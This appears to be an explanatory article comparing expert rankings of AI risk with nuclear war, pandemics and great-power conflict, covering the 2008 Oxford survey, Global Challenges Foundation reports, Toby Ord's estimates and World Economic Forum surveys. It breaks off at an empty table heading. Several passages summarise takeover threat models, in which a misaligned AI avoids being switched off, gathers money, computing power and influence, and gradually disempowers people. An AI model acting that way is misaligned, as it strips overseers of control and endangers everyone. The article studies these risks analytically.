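# How experts have ranked AI against nuclear war, pandemics and state conflict since 2015

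## What an expert risk ranking measures

An expert risk ranking orders dangers by the judgement of people who study them or who have a good record as forecasters. Researchers, forecasting groups and official bodies have published many such rankings since 2015, and artificial intelligence (AI) now often appears on them beside nuclear war, pandemics and conflict between states. Comparing AI risk with such known dangers, a practice called comparative framing, has also become common in public debate.

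The probabilities behind these rankings are largely opinions. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 66 sources on the probability of extreme disasters. They found that 45% of the sources, including every one that dealt with AI, relied at least partly on subjective judgement, without direct reference to a model, data or a formal argument. Other evidence is scarce. Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, points out that some of these dangers are extremely rare, that others have no precedent, and that some of the worst scenarios involve several problems interacting. Expert opinions can still be useful, but their meaning depends on the exact question the experts were asked.

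### Catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity, but writers disagree about how large. One proposal that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites sets the threshold at ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, sets it at 10% of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed somewhere between 17 and 100 million people, or 1–5% of those then alive, so it meets the first threshold but not the second. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs tournaments on long-range questions, describes a stricter threshold of more than 10% of all humans dying within five years. The forecasting figures in later sections use Hadshar's threshold.

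*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "extinction" in its strict biological sense, the death of all humans, so a disaster that killed billions but left some survivors would not qualify. The collapse of civilisation does not by itself imply extinction, because people live all over the world and some depend little on modern infrastructure. An event that wrecked the world's institutions would need some further mechanism to kill everyone. Some forecasting questions use a slightly higher threshold. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute counted any fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction.

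An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) gives several examples in which people survive. A nuclear war or a pandemic might leave a small population that lives at subsistence level and never regains advanced technology, or an oppressive regime might take permanent control of the world. For AI, the usual example is irreversible disempowerment, in which humans survive but no longer have a real say over their future.

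The word "permanent" in its definition makes existential catastrophe awkward to forecast. As Greaves observes, someone writing shortly after a global takeover could not know for certain whether it would last. By contrast, a census could in principle settle a question about deaths.

The choice of threshold can reverse an order. Take two invented dangers, A and B, and suppose that a panel gives these chances for the next 75 years:

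| Outcome | Danger A | Danger B | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe (more than 10% of people die within five years) | 10% | 3% | A |
| Extinction | 0.1% | 1% | B |
| Existential catastrophe | 0.5% | 4% | B |

Suppose a panel of experts compares two risks. Risk A, like a great war or a plague, could well kill a tenth of humanity but is very unlikely to kill everyone. Risk B is less likely to occur, but if it does, it has a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. A headline calling either one "the greater threat" would be accurate, because the panel considers A more likely to cause a catastrophe and B more likely to cause extinction.

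B's figure for existential catastrophe is higher than its figure for global catastrophe because an existential catastrophe need not kill many people. The 1% chance of sudden extinction counts toward both figures and is already included in the 3% for global catastrophe. In this example, B also carries a separate 3% chance that people permanently lose control of their future with few deaths, which adds only to the existential figure. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament produced a real reversal like the one between A and B when they ranked nuclear weapons above AI for global catastrophe but AI above nuclear weapons for extinction.

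### Probability, severity and horizon

All the figures in the table are probabilities, but Beard and colleagues define risk, in the technical sense, as the probability of a threat multiplied by its expected severity. Suppose that any catastrophe short of extinction kills 20% of people. The expected loss from A is 9.9% × 20% + 0.1% × 100%, or about 2.1% of humanity. For B it is 2% × 20% + 1% × 100%, or 1.4%. A again ranks first on expected deaths. Someone who gives great weight to the generations that extinction would prevent might still rank B first, but that disagreement is about values, not forecasts.

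A severity score rates how bad an event would be if it happened, for instance on a scale from 1 to 7. It does not measure probability, so a respondent can give the top score to something that will almost certainly never happen. Because the scale has a maximum, a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity and one that killed everybody might both receive a 7, although the second would kill ten times as many people.

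The horizon is the period that an estimate covers, such as two years, ten years or the time up to 2100. The choice of horizon affects estimates of some dangers more than others. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk comes from remaining in a vulnerable condition, and it builds up the longer that condition lasts. Nuclear war is an example, because the weapons exist and could be used in any year. A step risk is concentrated around a single event. McAleese classes the creation of the first superintelligence (an AI far more capable than the best human minds) as a step risk, because the danger would jump at that moment and would probably stop growing soon after.

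If danger A is a state risk with the same chance *p* every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A total of 10% over 75 years is about 0.14% a year, or 1.4% over ten years. If danger B depends on an invention that the panel is sure will not arrive within a decade, every ten-year figure for B is zero. A then leads on all three measures, including extinction, although nobody on the panel has changed their mind about either danger. A survey about the next two years will therefore tend to rank existing dangers higher than a survey about the period to 2100, which allows far more time for risks from AI to develop.

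A conditional forecast is a probability that assumes something else happens, such as the arrival of a powerful kind of AI. This removes some of the disagreement about when that event will happen. It also usually gives a higher probability for AI risk than an unconditional forecast does, so the two should not be listed in the same column.

### Averages and panels

Most expert surveys report the median, which is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size. The mean is the ordinary average, and for risks like these it can differ enormously from the median. Suppose five panellists put the chance of extinction from B at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 50%. The median is 1%, as in the table above, but the mean is 11.3%, nearly all of it from one person. Since a sudden extinction is also a global catastrophe, the panel's mean for B on global catastrophe must be at least 11.3% too. If all five put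 the chance of global catastrophe from A at roughly 10%, B ranks above A on that list by the mean, even though A ranks first by the median.

Medians can also be unreliable when combined. Beard and colleagues give the example of a group that estimates how likely superintelligence is, and then how likely it would be to kill everyone. Multiplying the two medians can give a result quite different from the group's median estimate of the chance that superintelligence will cause extinction.

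A risk ranking also depends on who is asked. A domain expert specializes in one of the dangers on the list, such as AI, nuclear weapons or disease. AI researchers are domain experts on AI but generally have little expertise in the other dangers, so a survey of them is weak evidence about how AI compares with the rest. A superforecaster is someone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions, mostly in politics and economics. Superforecasters may be less prone to groupthink than specialists, but Hadshar notes that there is little evidence that their accuracy extends to technical fields or distant dates.

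Beard and colleagues set out the usual argument for pooling opinions, which assumes that each person is slightly more likely to be right than wrong and judges independently. Individual errors then tend to cancel out, but adding more people does not remove errors that the whole group shares.

### Where an overlapping disaster goes

A ranking also depends on how finely the list divides each danger. If danger B, with a 3% chance of global catastrophe, is split into three items of 1% each, a danger at 2% moves from below B to above all three. But splitting can also raise the total, because people tend to judge a category more probable when they see its parts named, an effect psychologists call unpacking bias. Experts who agree completely may therefore produce different rankings if one list has a single entry for AI and another has separate entries for AI weapons, AI-assisted crime and runaway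 AI.

The categories overlap. If terrorists used an AI system to design a pathogen that killed a billion people, the disaster would be both an engineered pandemic and a case of malicious use, in which people deliberately employ AI to cause harm. Similarly, if an AI system in a military command network triggered a nuclear launch, the disaster could be classed under AI or nuclear war. Even in loss of control, where AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people cannot stop, the deaths might come from a virus or a missile. According to Hadshar, several teams in the 2022 tournament named biological and nuclear weapons among the means by which AI could cause a catastrophe. The organisers also asked separately about nuclear weapons and, in a follow-up survey, about engineered pathogens, so the same disaster could contribute to two of the figures.

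In a hypothetical example, the risk from engineered pandemics is 4%, half of which depends on AI design, and the risk from loss of control is a further 3%.

- If the weapon decides the heading, pandemics stand at 4% and AI at 3%.
- If the contribution of AI decides it, AI stands at 5% and pandemics at 2%.
- If both headings include the shared cases, the figures are 4% and 5%. They add up to 9%, although the chance of any of these disasters is at most 7%.

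Each of these rules is valid. A health ministry can sensibly count risks by weapon, because it will need vaccines no matter who or what designed the virus. For someone deciding how to regulate AI, it is more useful to estimate how much danger would go away without AI.

AI may also act as a risk amplifier, which makes other dangers more likely or worse and is not ranked as a separate disaster. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) use the related concept of an "existential risk factor", which raises the probability of an existential catastrophe or weakens the ability to respond to one. Their standard example is a war between great powers, which might not threaten humanity's survival by itself but could push governments towards weapons that do. They argue that AI already in use could have a similar effect, for instance by intensifying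 an arms race between states. If they are right, the figures for war and pandemics include some of the danger from AI, and AI could rank low while still contributing heavily to those risks.

### When a change counts as a trend

Two surveys can differ in any of these choices, which may explain a difference in their results. Only repeating a question in the same words to a similar panel can show that opinion has changed.

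Even a modest change of panel can mislead readers who compare medians. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%. When Hadshar counted only the 78 who also answered the follow-up survey, the median of their original answers was 0.225%, about two fifths lower. The follow-up survey also asked about "human extinction" without repeating the threshold of 5,000 survivors, so the wording differs between the two rounds as well.

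"By 2100" covered 92 years in 2008 but covers only 74 in 2026, so the same question covers a shorter period each time it is repeated. If a risk has a constant annual probability, the correct answer should fall slightly with each repetition.

Comparisons across different studies are weaker still. The 2008 estimate of 5% for AI is for extinction by 2100, while the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of one in ten is for existential catastrophe over a hundred years, so the second cannot be read as a doubling of the first.

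### The Oxford survey of 2008

The 5% comes from a conference. In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, held a four-day meeting on global catastrophic risks. Nick Bostrom, its director, thought that it might be the first ever to consider the whole range of them, as Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?* reported from the opening. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, describe how an informal questionnaire went round among the participants. It asked for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100, at three levels of death. The panel was simply whoever attended and chose to answer, and the report gives no count of them. These were the medians:

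| Danger | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
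| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction from any cause | – | – | 19% |

AI ranks seventh of the eight dangers at a million deaths but ties for first at extinction. Its median is the same at a billion deaths as at extinction, as if an AI disaster that killed a billion people would almost always kill everyone. For nuclear war, the median falls tenfold from a billion deaths to extinction, and for natural pandemics it falls a hundredfold.

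Speakers at the conference took a similar view. Ronald Bailey wrote in *The End of Humanity*, his report for Reason from the final day, that the presenters on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism acknowledged that neither could wipe out humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on AI at the Singularity Institute, told the audience that a hostile superintelligence would leave people nowhere to hide. Anyone who accepts that premise has little reason to expect survivors. AI's high rank depends mostly on that premise, which the survey did not test.

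Weapons made by molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of manufacturing with trillions of tiny machines, tied with AI at 5%. In 2025 ÓhÉigeartaigh still listed this kind of manufacturing among technologies that exist only in theory. That is a reason not to read much into the top of the list, although it does not refute a forecast for 2100.

The rows overlap, as described above. "All wars" includes all nuclear wars, and a nanotechnology weapon fired in a war belongs in two rows. Participants also estimated total deaths for wars and AI, but only deaths in the single biggest outbreak for pandemics. This raises the estimate for war relative to pandemics at the lower death tolls, where several smaller conflicts can add up to a million deaths. It matters much less for extinction.

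Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They had left out blank answers, but some blanks might have meant a probability of zero, and counting those as zeros would have lowered the medians. They also warned of unpacking bias, optimism, pessimism and the availability heuristic, which is judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind. Beard and colleagues add that people who fill in a questionnaire at a conference may influence one another, and that the speakers may have influenced these respondents too.

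## Two published tables of odds: the Global Challenges Foundation in 2015 and Toby Ord in 2020

Seven years after the Oxford conference, the Global Challenges Foundation's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015) again compared AI with other extreme dangers. Its main authors were Dennis Pamlin, a project manager at the foundation, and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute. Toby Ord, who worked at the same institute as Armstrong, published his own odds in *The Precipice* (2020). The two tables are not fully independent, because Pamlin and Armstrong thank Ord among the specialists who advised them.

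### Infinite impact

Pamlin and Armstrong listed only dangers that could have an "infinite impact", meaning either the death of all humans or a collapse of civilisation into great suffering, with no recovery. They took the idea partly from Bostrom's work on existential risk but narrowed it to dangers whose probability or damage people can influence. This excludes a nearby gamma-ray burst, for example, because nobody could do anything about it. A future in which people lived comfortably but had permanently lost control to machines would be an existential catastrophe but would not clearly count as an infinite impact.

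The word "infinite" comes from the difficulty of putting a price on extinction. If humanity lasts another 50 million years, with a steady population of six billion and lives of 100 years, about three quadrillion more people will be born. At $50,000 per life, extinction would cost $150 quintillion. Pamlin and Armstrong thought that such sums were probably far too low, and that infinity might be a good approximation. But if all twelve dangers are infinitely severe, multiplying probability by severity can't rank them, and only their probabilities can be compared.

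The report also gives odds for a lesser disaster that passes the "infinite impact threshold", meaning it could start a chain of events leading to the collapse of civilisation and then to an infinite impact. Experts tentatively suggested a threshold of two billion fairly quick deaths. That was more than a quarter of the world's population in 2015, well above the 10% that defines a global catastrophe in the later forecasting studies.

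### The odds of 2015

Pamlin and Armstrong based their odds on existing estimates rather than a survey. For each danger, they settled on a "best current estimate" and rated how well researchers understood the path to disaster and how much data they had. The Global Challenges Foundation's executive summary calls the results "placeholder estimates", which the project team hoped to improve with better methods. The endnotes list sources for most of the figures but give no calculation linking the sources to the figures.

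These are the figures for some of the main dangers, over 100 years except where noted:

| Danger | Passing the threshold | Infinite impact |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0–10% | 0–10% |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% |
| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% |
| Extreme climate change (200 years) | 5% | 0.01% |
| Unknown consequences | 5% | 0.1% |

On these figures, one in a thousand nuclear wars that passed the threshold would have an infinite impact. The outcome depends largely on whether the war causes a nuclear winter, in which smoke high in the atmosphere blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. For pandemics, the ratio is one in 50,000. Pamlin and Armstrong explain that a disease would not directly damage infrastructure or ecosystems, so the survivors would be better able to recover.

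The table lists synthetic biology, the design of new biological systems, separately from pandemics because it adds human intention or laboratory accidents to the ordinary risk of disease. Nuclear war and pandemics tie at 5% for passing the threshold, but combining pandemics with synthetic biology would put disease first at about 6%. Disease would also rank above nuclear war for infinite impact, at roughly 0.01% against 0.005%.

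AI was the only risk for which Pamlin and Armstrong gave a range of odds, and they described it as the least understood. By "AI" they meant a machine with general intelligence, not the specialised software of the time. Nobody could say in detail what such a machine would look like, or trace the steps from existing technology to a catastrophe. The only available estimates came from a small group that included many people with "a passion for AI".

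They had a separate reason for giving AI the same range in both columns. They thought that an AI capable of killing billions could probably also kill everyone, since it would quickly move beyond human control. The executive summary calls AI a "unique risk" because extinction is more likely than a lesser disaster. The argument is that a very intelligent system would seek resources and greater intelligence whatever its goals were, and would have no reason to preserve humans unless its goals included human survival. The Oxford participants of 2008 had also given AI equal odds of causing a billion deaths and of causing extinction.

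This resemblance is weak confirmation, because the endnotes cite only two sources for the AI figure, the 2008 survey and a collection of estimates that Alexander Kruel posted on a blog in 2013. The survey's median of 5% is exactly in the middle of the 2015 range. The sources for nuclear war include climate modelling and analyses of deterrence.

AI has no definite rank because its range of probabilities starts at zero. At the bottom of the range, AI is the least likely of the dangers with figures to have an infinite impact, and at the top it is a hundred times likelier than the next. AI would outrank nuclear war for infinite impact if its true probability were above 0.005%, one two-thousandth of the range's upper limit. It would need a probability above 5% to outrank nuclear war at the threshold of two billion deaths. Someone who put AI's probability at 1% would therefore rank nuclear war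 first at that threshold and AI first for infinite impact.

### The later reports and military AI

The Global Challenges Foundation gave AI its own chapter, alongside chapters on nuclear warfare and pandemics, in its *Global Challenges Annual Report 2018* (2018) and *Global Catastrophic Risks 2020* (2020). *Global Catastrophic Risks 2024* (2024) covered only climate change, ecological collapse and weapons of mass destruction. AI returned in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, published in December 2025, but under the narrower heading "AI in military decision-making". That report's other four chapters covered climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction and asteroids, but not pandemics.

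Denise Garcia, a political scientist at Northeastern University, wrote the main article on AI for the 2026 edition. It covers software that analyses battlefield data and recommends actions to commanders. She argues that the software's speed leaves people less time to think, that its recommendations can be hard to understand, and that an enemy could manipulate its data. She sees the gravest danger in using AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons, where a false alarm might push leaders into authorising a launch before they understood what was happening.

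In 2015 Pamlin and Armstrong mentioned AI-enabled warfare, but their odds were mainly about a superintelligent system pursuing its own goals. In Garcia's worst case, people are killed by nuclear weapons, and AI makes the use of those weapons more likely. Since that outcome is a nuclear war, it makes more sense to ask how much this kind of AI adds to the chance of one than whether it is more dangerous than nuclear war. Neither the AI chapter nor the weapons chapter gives any odds.

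Wilfred Wan, who directs research on weapons of mass destruction at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, writes in the same edition that AI in nuclear command is an important topic, but that the wider mixing of nuclear and conventional forces is arguably more worrying. An attack on a satellite or an airfield, for instance, might look like an attempt to disable nuclear weapons even if the attacker had no such aim.

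Garcia's narrower chapter is about something other than superintelligence, so it does not show that the Foundation's experts came to think superintelligence less dangerous. Under the previous section's rule for trends, the difference between the chapters counts as a change of question and authors.

### Ord's odds

*The Precipice* gives Ord's personal estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next 100 years. The last column compares his figures with the Global Challenges Foundation's 2015 figures for infinite impact.

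| Danger | Ord's estimate | Compared with the 2015 report |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Equal to the top of the range |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | About 330 times higher |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 20 times higher |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 10 times higher, over half the period |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 100 times higher |
| All existential risks | 1 in 6 | No total given |

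"Unaligned" AI means AI whose goals conflict with human values. Existential catastrophe is a broader category than infinite impact, which explains some of the difference between the two tables but seems unlikely to explain a factor of 330.

The estimates for AI are closer together than those for nuclear war. The 2008 survey gave AI a 5% chance of causing extinction, the 2015 report gave 0–10% for infinite impact, and Ord gave 10% for existential catastrophe. For nuclear war the figures are 1%, 0.005% and 0.1%, so the highest is 200 times the lowest. The odds for AI are therefore five times those for nuclear war in the 2008 survey, a hundred times in Ord's table, and two thousand times at the top of the 2015 range. Most of this variation comes from the estimates for nuclear war, even though far more is known about nuclear weapons than about superintelligence.

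### Why Ord put AI above nuclear war

Ord's figure of 1 in 1,000 is his estimate of the chance that a nuclear war will happen and destroy humanity's long-term potential, not the chance of nuclear war alone. If the chance of a war large enough to pass the Foundation's threshold is 5% per century, as in the 2015 report, Ord's estimate implies that about one such war in 50 would lead to an existential catastrophe.

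Ord thought nuclear war was unlikely to cause extinction because some people would probably survive even a severe nuclear winter. Places such as New Zealand and south-eastern Australia might escape direct attack and cool less, and they could keep much of their technology and many of their institutions. A war could kill billions and still leave enough survivors to rebuild. Ord's low figure is therefore a poor guide to how nuclear war would rank as a global catastrophe.

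For AI, Ord reasoned from the possibility that machines will outperform humans at almost every task. Humans control their future largely because of their mental abilities, and they might lose that control to systems with greater abilities. Researchers do not know how to specify human values completely, so such a system could have different goals. It would then have reasons to avoid being switched off and to gain money, computing power and influence. Survivors in a remote country might not be safe, since the system could still work against any attempt to regain control.

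Ord understood the expert community to believe that such machines had roughly a 1 in 2 chance of arriving within the century. If less capable systems add little to the risk, his overall figure of 1 in 10 implies that the machines' arrival would have about a 1 in 5 chance of leading to an existential catastrophe. A reader who was certain the machines would arrive but otherwise accepted Ord's reasoning would put the risk from AI at about 1 in 5 and could leave the figure for nuclear war unchanged.

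Ord's estimates also allow for the possibility that humanity would start to take these dangers much more seriously. He wrote that they would have been substantially higher if he had assumed that concern and spending stayed the same. His 1 in 10 is therefore an average over futures with good and bad precautions, and with and without advanced AI.

### War between great powers

Ord's table lists no form of conflict between states other than nuclear war. He treats war between great powers as an "existential risk factor", a concept that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen later applied to present-day AI. Such a war would make the use of dangerous weapons more likely, and it could destroy the trust that countries need to manage climate change or develop AI safely.

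Ord estimated the effect of war between great powers by asking how much of the total risk would disappear if everyone knew that these powers would not fight one another during the century. He guessed about a tenth. A tenth of 1 in 6 is 1 in 60, or about 1.7%, which is about 17 times his figure for nuclear war. By this measure, war between great powers contributes more to the total than most of the dangers that have their own row in his table.

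The 1.7% is already included in the figures for AI, pandemics and the other dangers, so adding it to the table would count it twice. It is an estimate of how much safer the world would be without such wars. A government deciding whether to invest in diplomacy would learn more from it than from the 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war.

### The 2024 reassessment

Ord returned to four of the dangers in a 2024 lecture, *The Precipice revisited*. The lecture and his book give the same person's judgments of the same kinds of catastrophe, whereas the 2015 report and the book do not. He said which way the risk had moved for two of the dangers and described the changes in the other two as mixed.

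- **Climate change:** the risk had fallen. Projections of future emissions were lower, and scientists had narrowed the range of warming that they expected from a given rise in carbon dioxide.
- **Nuclear war:** the risk had risen, because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. Funding for work to reduce nuclear risk had also collapsed.
- **Pandemics:** COVID-19 had exposed weaknesses in global institutions and in preparedness, but it had also led to faster vaccine development.
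- **AI:** the leading systems had changed from agents that learn by trial and reward to language models, which learn largely from human writing. Public awareness of the dangers had grown considerably, and governments had begun to focus on regulation.

The changes in the risks of nuclear war and climate change separate two dangers that had both been put at 1 in 1,000, but they affect the gap between nuclear war and AI much less. Even a tenfold increase would raise the risk of nuclear war only to 1 in 100, a tenth of the 2020 figure for AI.

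### Objections to one person's odds

Nobody can check Ord's record on forecasts of this kind. The period runs to about 2120, and humanity's survival would be consistent with a risk of either 1 in 6 or 1 in 6,000. A single author also lacks the main advantage of a panel, which is that some individual errors may cancel out. Ord writes in the book that his figures draw on more knowledge and judgement than he could fit into its chapters, and that they are not the final word. That is a fair description of expert judgement, but it means readers cannot reconstruct the numbers from the book's arguments.

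Another objection is that a figure such as 1 in 30 looks more exact than it is. Ord himself wrote that the estimates were meant "to show the right order of magnitude" and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. That gives a range of about 3% to 30% for AI and about 1% to 10% for engineered pandemics. These ranges overlap, so even by Ord's account either could be the larger risk. The range for nuclear war, about 0.03% to 0.3%, lies entirely below the range for AI.

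Readers may rely too heavily on the numbers despite caveats. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* raises the concern that people could anchor on them, starting from Ord's figures and adjusting too little when forming their own. If later forecasters did this, their agreement with Ord would partly reflect his book's influence. But leaving the numbers out would make the estimates less precise, since a phrase such as "a serious risk" could describe both 1 in 30 and 1 in 1,000.

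James Fodor's *Critical review of 'The Precipice'* (2020) disputed Ord's estimates, mainly those for AI and engineered pandemics. Together these two come to about 13%, or roughly four fifths of his total of 1 in 6. If both were a hundred times too high, the total would fall to a few per cent, most of it from Ord's allowance for other and unforeseen dangers from human activity.

The choice of method can matter as much as any argument. Suppose two people agree that a piece of evidence is five times as likely to appear if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it will not. If one starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other with 1 in 20, they end at about 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 5. Evidence this weak leaves them almost as far apart, proportionally, as they were at the start. If the evidence were a million times as likely, both would end above 99%.

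People often estimate the odds of unprecedented events by starting with a tiny probability and raising it only when there is a lot of hard evidence. Ord preferred to start with a probability that reflects one's overall impression and then adjust it. He agreed that the two approaches converge when evidence is plentiful, and that the evidence about AI was far from conclusive. His approach avoids assuming that a risk is small because it is unproven, but it makes the result depend heavily on whose impressions are used.

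Pamlin and Armstrong recount that nuclear weapons raised a similar problem during the Second World War, when the physicist Edward Teller made a rough calculation suggesting that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end human life. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American bomb project, had the calculation checked, and the resulting study concluded that Teller was wrong. Physicists could settle most of that question with known equations. Ord had no comparable calculation for AI, so his figure of 1 in 10 stayed close to his initial impression.

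## The World Economic Forum's yearly survey, 2015 to 2026

The World Economic Forum, best known for its annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, has published a report on global risks every year since 2006. Its rankings come from the Global Risks Perception Survey of roughly a thousand people, whereas Ord's table records one person's judgement. The survey also covers less extreme risks, so AI and nuclear weapons appear on the same list as inflation, pollution and labour shortages. The main rankings use severity scores, and the survey doesn't produce odds of catastrophe.

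### Picking a crisis and scoring severity

For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum surveyed academics, business leaders, officials and campaigners in its network between 12 August and 22 September 2025. It received 1,564 responses and kept 1,302 after removing duplicates, blank forms and forms completed in under two minutes. Respondents worked from a list of 33 economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological risks.

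The survey asks about three time periods. For the coming year, each respondent picked the one risk "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale in 2026", and the Forum counted the picks. For the next two years and the next ten, respondents scored the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk from 1 (low) to 7 (high), taking into account harm to people, the economy and the environment worldwide. The Forum ranked these risks by their average scores. In all, 1,105 people scored at least one risk.

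The same opinions can produce different rankings under the two methods. Suppose 4 of 100 respondents expect AI to cause the crisis of the year and give it a severity score of 7, while the other 96 give it a 3. AI's average is 3.16, which would put it near the bottom of the severity list. But 4% of the picks can still put it in the top ten, because respondents spread their choices over 33 risks.

The word "likely" makes the severity question ambiguous. Some respondents may rate how much damage an event would do if it happened, while others may give a terrible event a lower score because they doubt it will happen in the period. A respondent who ignores likelihood would probably give nuclear weapons a 7 for both time horizons, but one who allows for it might give them a 2 or a 3.

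The World Economic Forum also sets no minimum number of deaths for a global risk, which it defines as a possible event or condition that would harm "a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources". A long recession meets that definition without being a global catastrophe.

### The results for 2026

Geoeconomic confrontation, the use of tools such as tariffs and sanctions against rival countries, came first as the likely crisis of 2026. These are the results that the World Economic Forum published for some of the main risks:

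| Risk | Crisis of 2026 | Severity over two years | Severity over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoeconomic confrontation | 1st (18%) | 1st | 19th |
| State-based armed conflict | 2nd (14%) | 5th | 12th |
| Extreme weather events | 3rd (8%) | 4th | 1st |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 5th (7%) | 2nd | 4th |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 8th (4%) | 30th | 5th |
| Cyber insecurity | 9th (3%) | 6th | 8th |
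| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 22nd (1%) | 28th | 20th |
| Infectious diseases | 26th (1%) | 27th | 22nd |

About 50 people picked AI as the crisis of 2026, which placed it eighth, but it ranked only 30th for severity over a two-year period that includes 2026. This could be because the first ranking counts picks and the second averages scores, as in the example above.

AI ranks 30th on the survey's two-year list and fifth on its ten-year list, the largest rise of any risk. This shows that respondents expected AI to do more harm by 2036 than by 2028. Some reporters mistook the difference for a change over time. The Nightly's *Tariffs and AI’s downside pose top global risks for business*, an Australian news report, described AI as having risen from 30th place "as of last year" to fifth in the latest rankings.

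Ranks also make small differences look large. The World Economic Forum's respondents gave AI an average score of 3.50 over two years and 5.28 over ten. Economic downturn ranks 11th over two years with a score of 4.09, which puts it 19 places above AI but only 0.59 of a point ahead. Over ten years, its score rises to 4.31 but its rank falls to 24th, because respondents raised their scores for many other risks by more.

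Although the panel ranked AI fifth, 18% of respondents expected a calm or stable outlook for technology over the next ten years, a larger share than for the economy, the environment, society or geopolitics.

### Nuclear and biological weapons

The item for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons ranks two places above AI on the two-year list and 15 places below it on the ten-year list. The longer horizon helps explain why AI overtakes weapons, but not why weapons rank so low on both lists. Pollution ranks far above weapons on both, at ninth over two years and tenth over ten.

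One reason may be that the item is so broad. The World Economic Forum defines it to include accidents at chemical plants and biological laboratories and the sabotage of nuclear power stations, as well as the release of weapons. A respondent thinking of a chemical leak could reasonably score it much lower than one thinking of a nuclear war.

The list also divides the worst disasters among several items. A nuclear war between two countries could count as state-based armed conflict, which ranks much higher than the weapons item. An engineered pandemic could fall under weapons or under infectious diseases, whose definition covers the release of man-made pathogens. It could also fall under "adverse outcomes of frontier technologies", which includes biotechnology, or under AI if AI had helped to design the pathogen. The ranks therefore cannot measure the panel's overall concern about engineered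 pandemics.

Many respondents probably also lower their scores for events they consider unlikely. The 2020 report, for which respondents scored likelihood and impact separately, supports this reading. Weapons of mass destruction came second by impact but did not make the top ten by likelihood. If people with similar views now combine the two judgements in one score, weapons would end up in the lower half of the list. The panel and the definition have changed since 2020, so other explanations are possible, but this one is more plausible than the panel believing that a nuclear war would do less harm than pollution.

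Respondents under 30 ranked the weapons item tenth among risks over the next ten years, while the whole panel ranked it 20th. Only 139 respondents were under 30, so a few strong opinions could have moved the item several places.

### What "adverse outcomes of AI" covers

The Forum defines the AI item to include any "intended or unintended negative consequences" of advances in AI for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies. The 2026 report's chapter on AI shows how broad this definition is.

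The chapter starts with jobs, citing one estimate that technological and economic change will displace 92 million jobs worldwide by 2030 but create 170 million. A much bleaker estimate is that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level office jobs in the United States within five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. In the World Economic Forum's worst case for labour markets, productivity and unemployment rise together, and most of the gains go to highly skilled workers and owners of capital. The chapter also discusses whether people would lose their sense of purpose if machines did most of their work.

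The Forum also warns that if convincing fake videos become common enough, voters may be unable to tell which evidence is real, and politicians may be able to dismiss genuine scandals as fabrications. It describes an automated warning system that misreads a missile test and triggers a response from an adversary's AI system, starting a war by mistake. It also discusses small groups using AI to design biological weapons.

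The Forum calls loss of control "the ultimate threat to societies". It describes a mostly gradual process in which AI systems take over more tasks in business, culture and government until people have little influence left. If that became permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe, but the survey has no question about how likely this is, or about extinction.

A respondent who expects mass unemployment and one who fears human extinction could both give AI a 6. Both answers count the same in the average, so AI's fifth place is compatible with almost any view of its chance of killing everyone, and a score of 5.28 cannot be converted into a probability like Ord's. Similarly, extreme weather's first place over ten years does not mean the panel thinks storms and heatwaves are more likely than AI to end humanity.

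The AI item is broadly defined, but other items on the list cover many of the same harms. The World Economic Forum suggests that AI ranks low over two years because respondents see its dangers as distant or as part of more current risks, such as armed conflict and misinformation. Misinformation ranks second over two years and cyber insecurity sixth, and AI can make both worse. A respondent worried about fake videos could consistently give misinformation a 7 and AI a 3. If respondents scored this way, the AI item would understate how much harm they expected AI to contribute to.

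### Ranks by report year

The table gives the ranks of the four dangers in four editions. A dash marks a missing figure.

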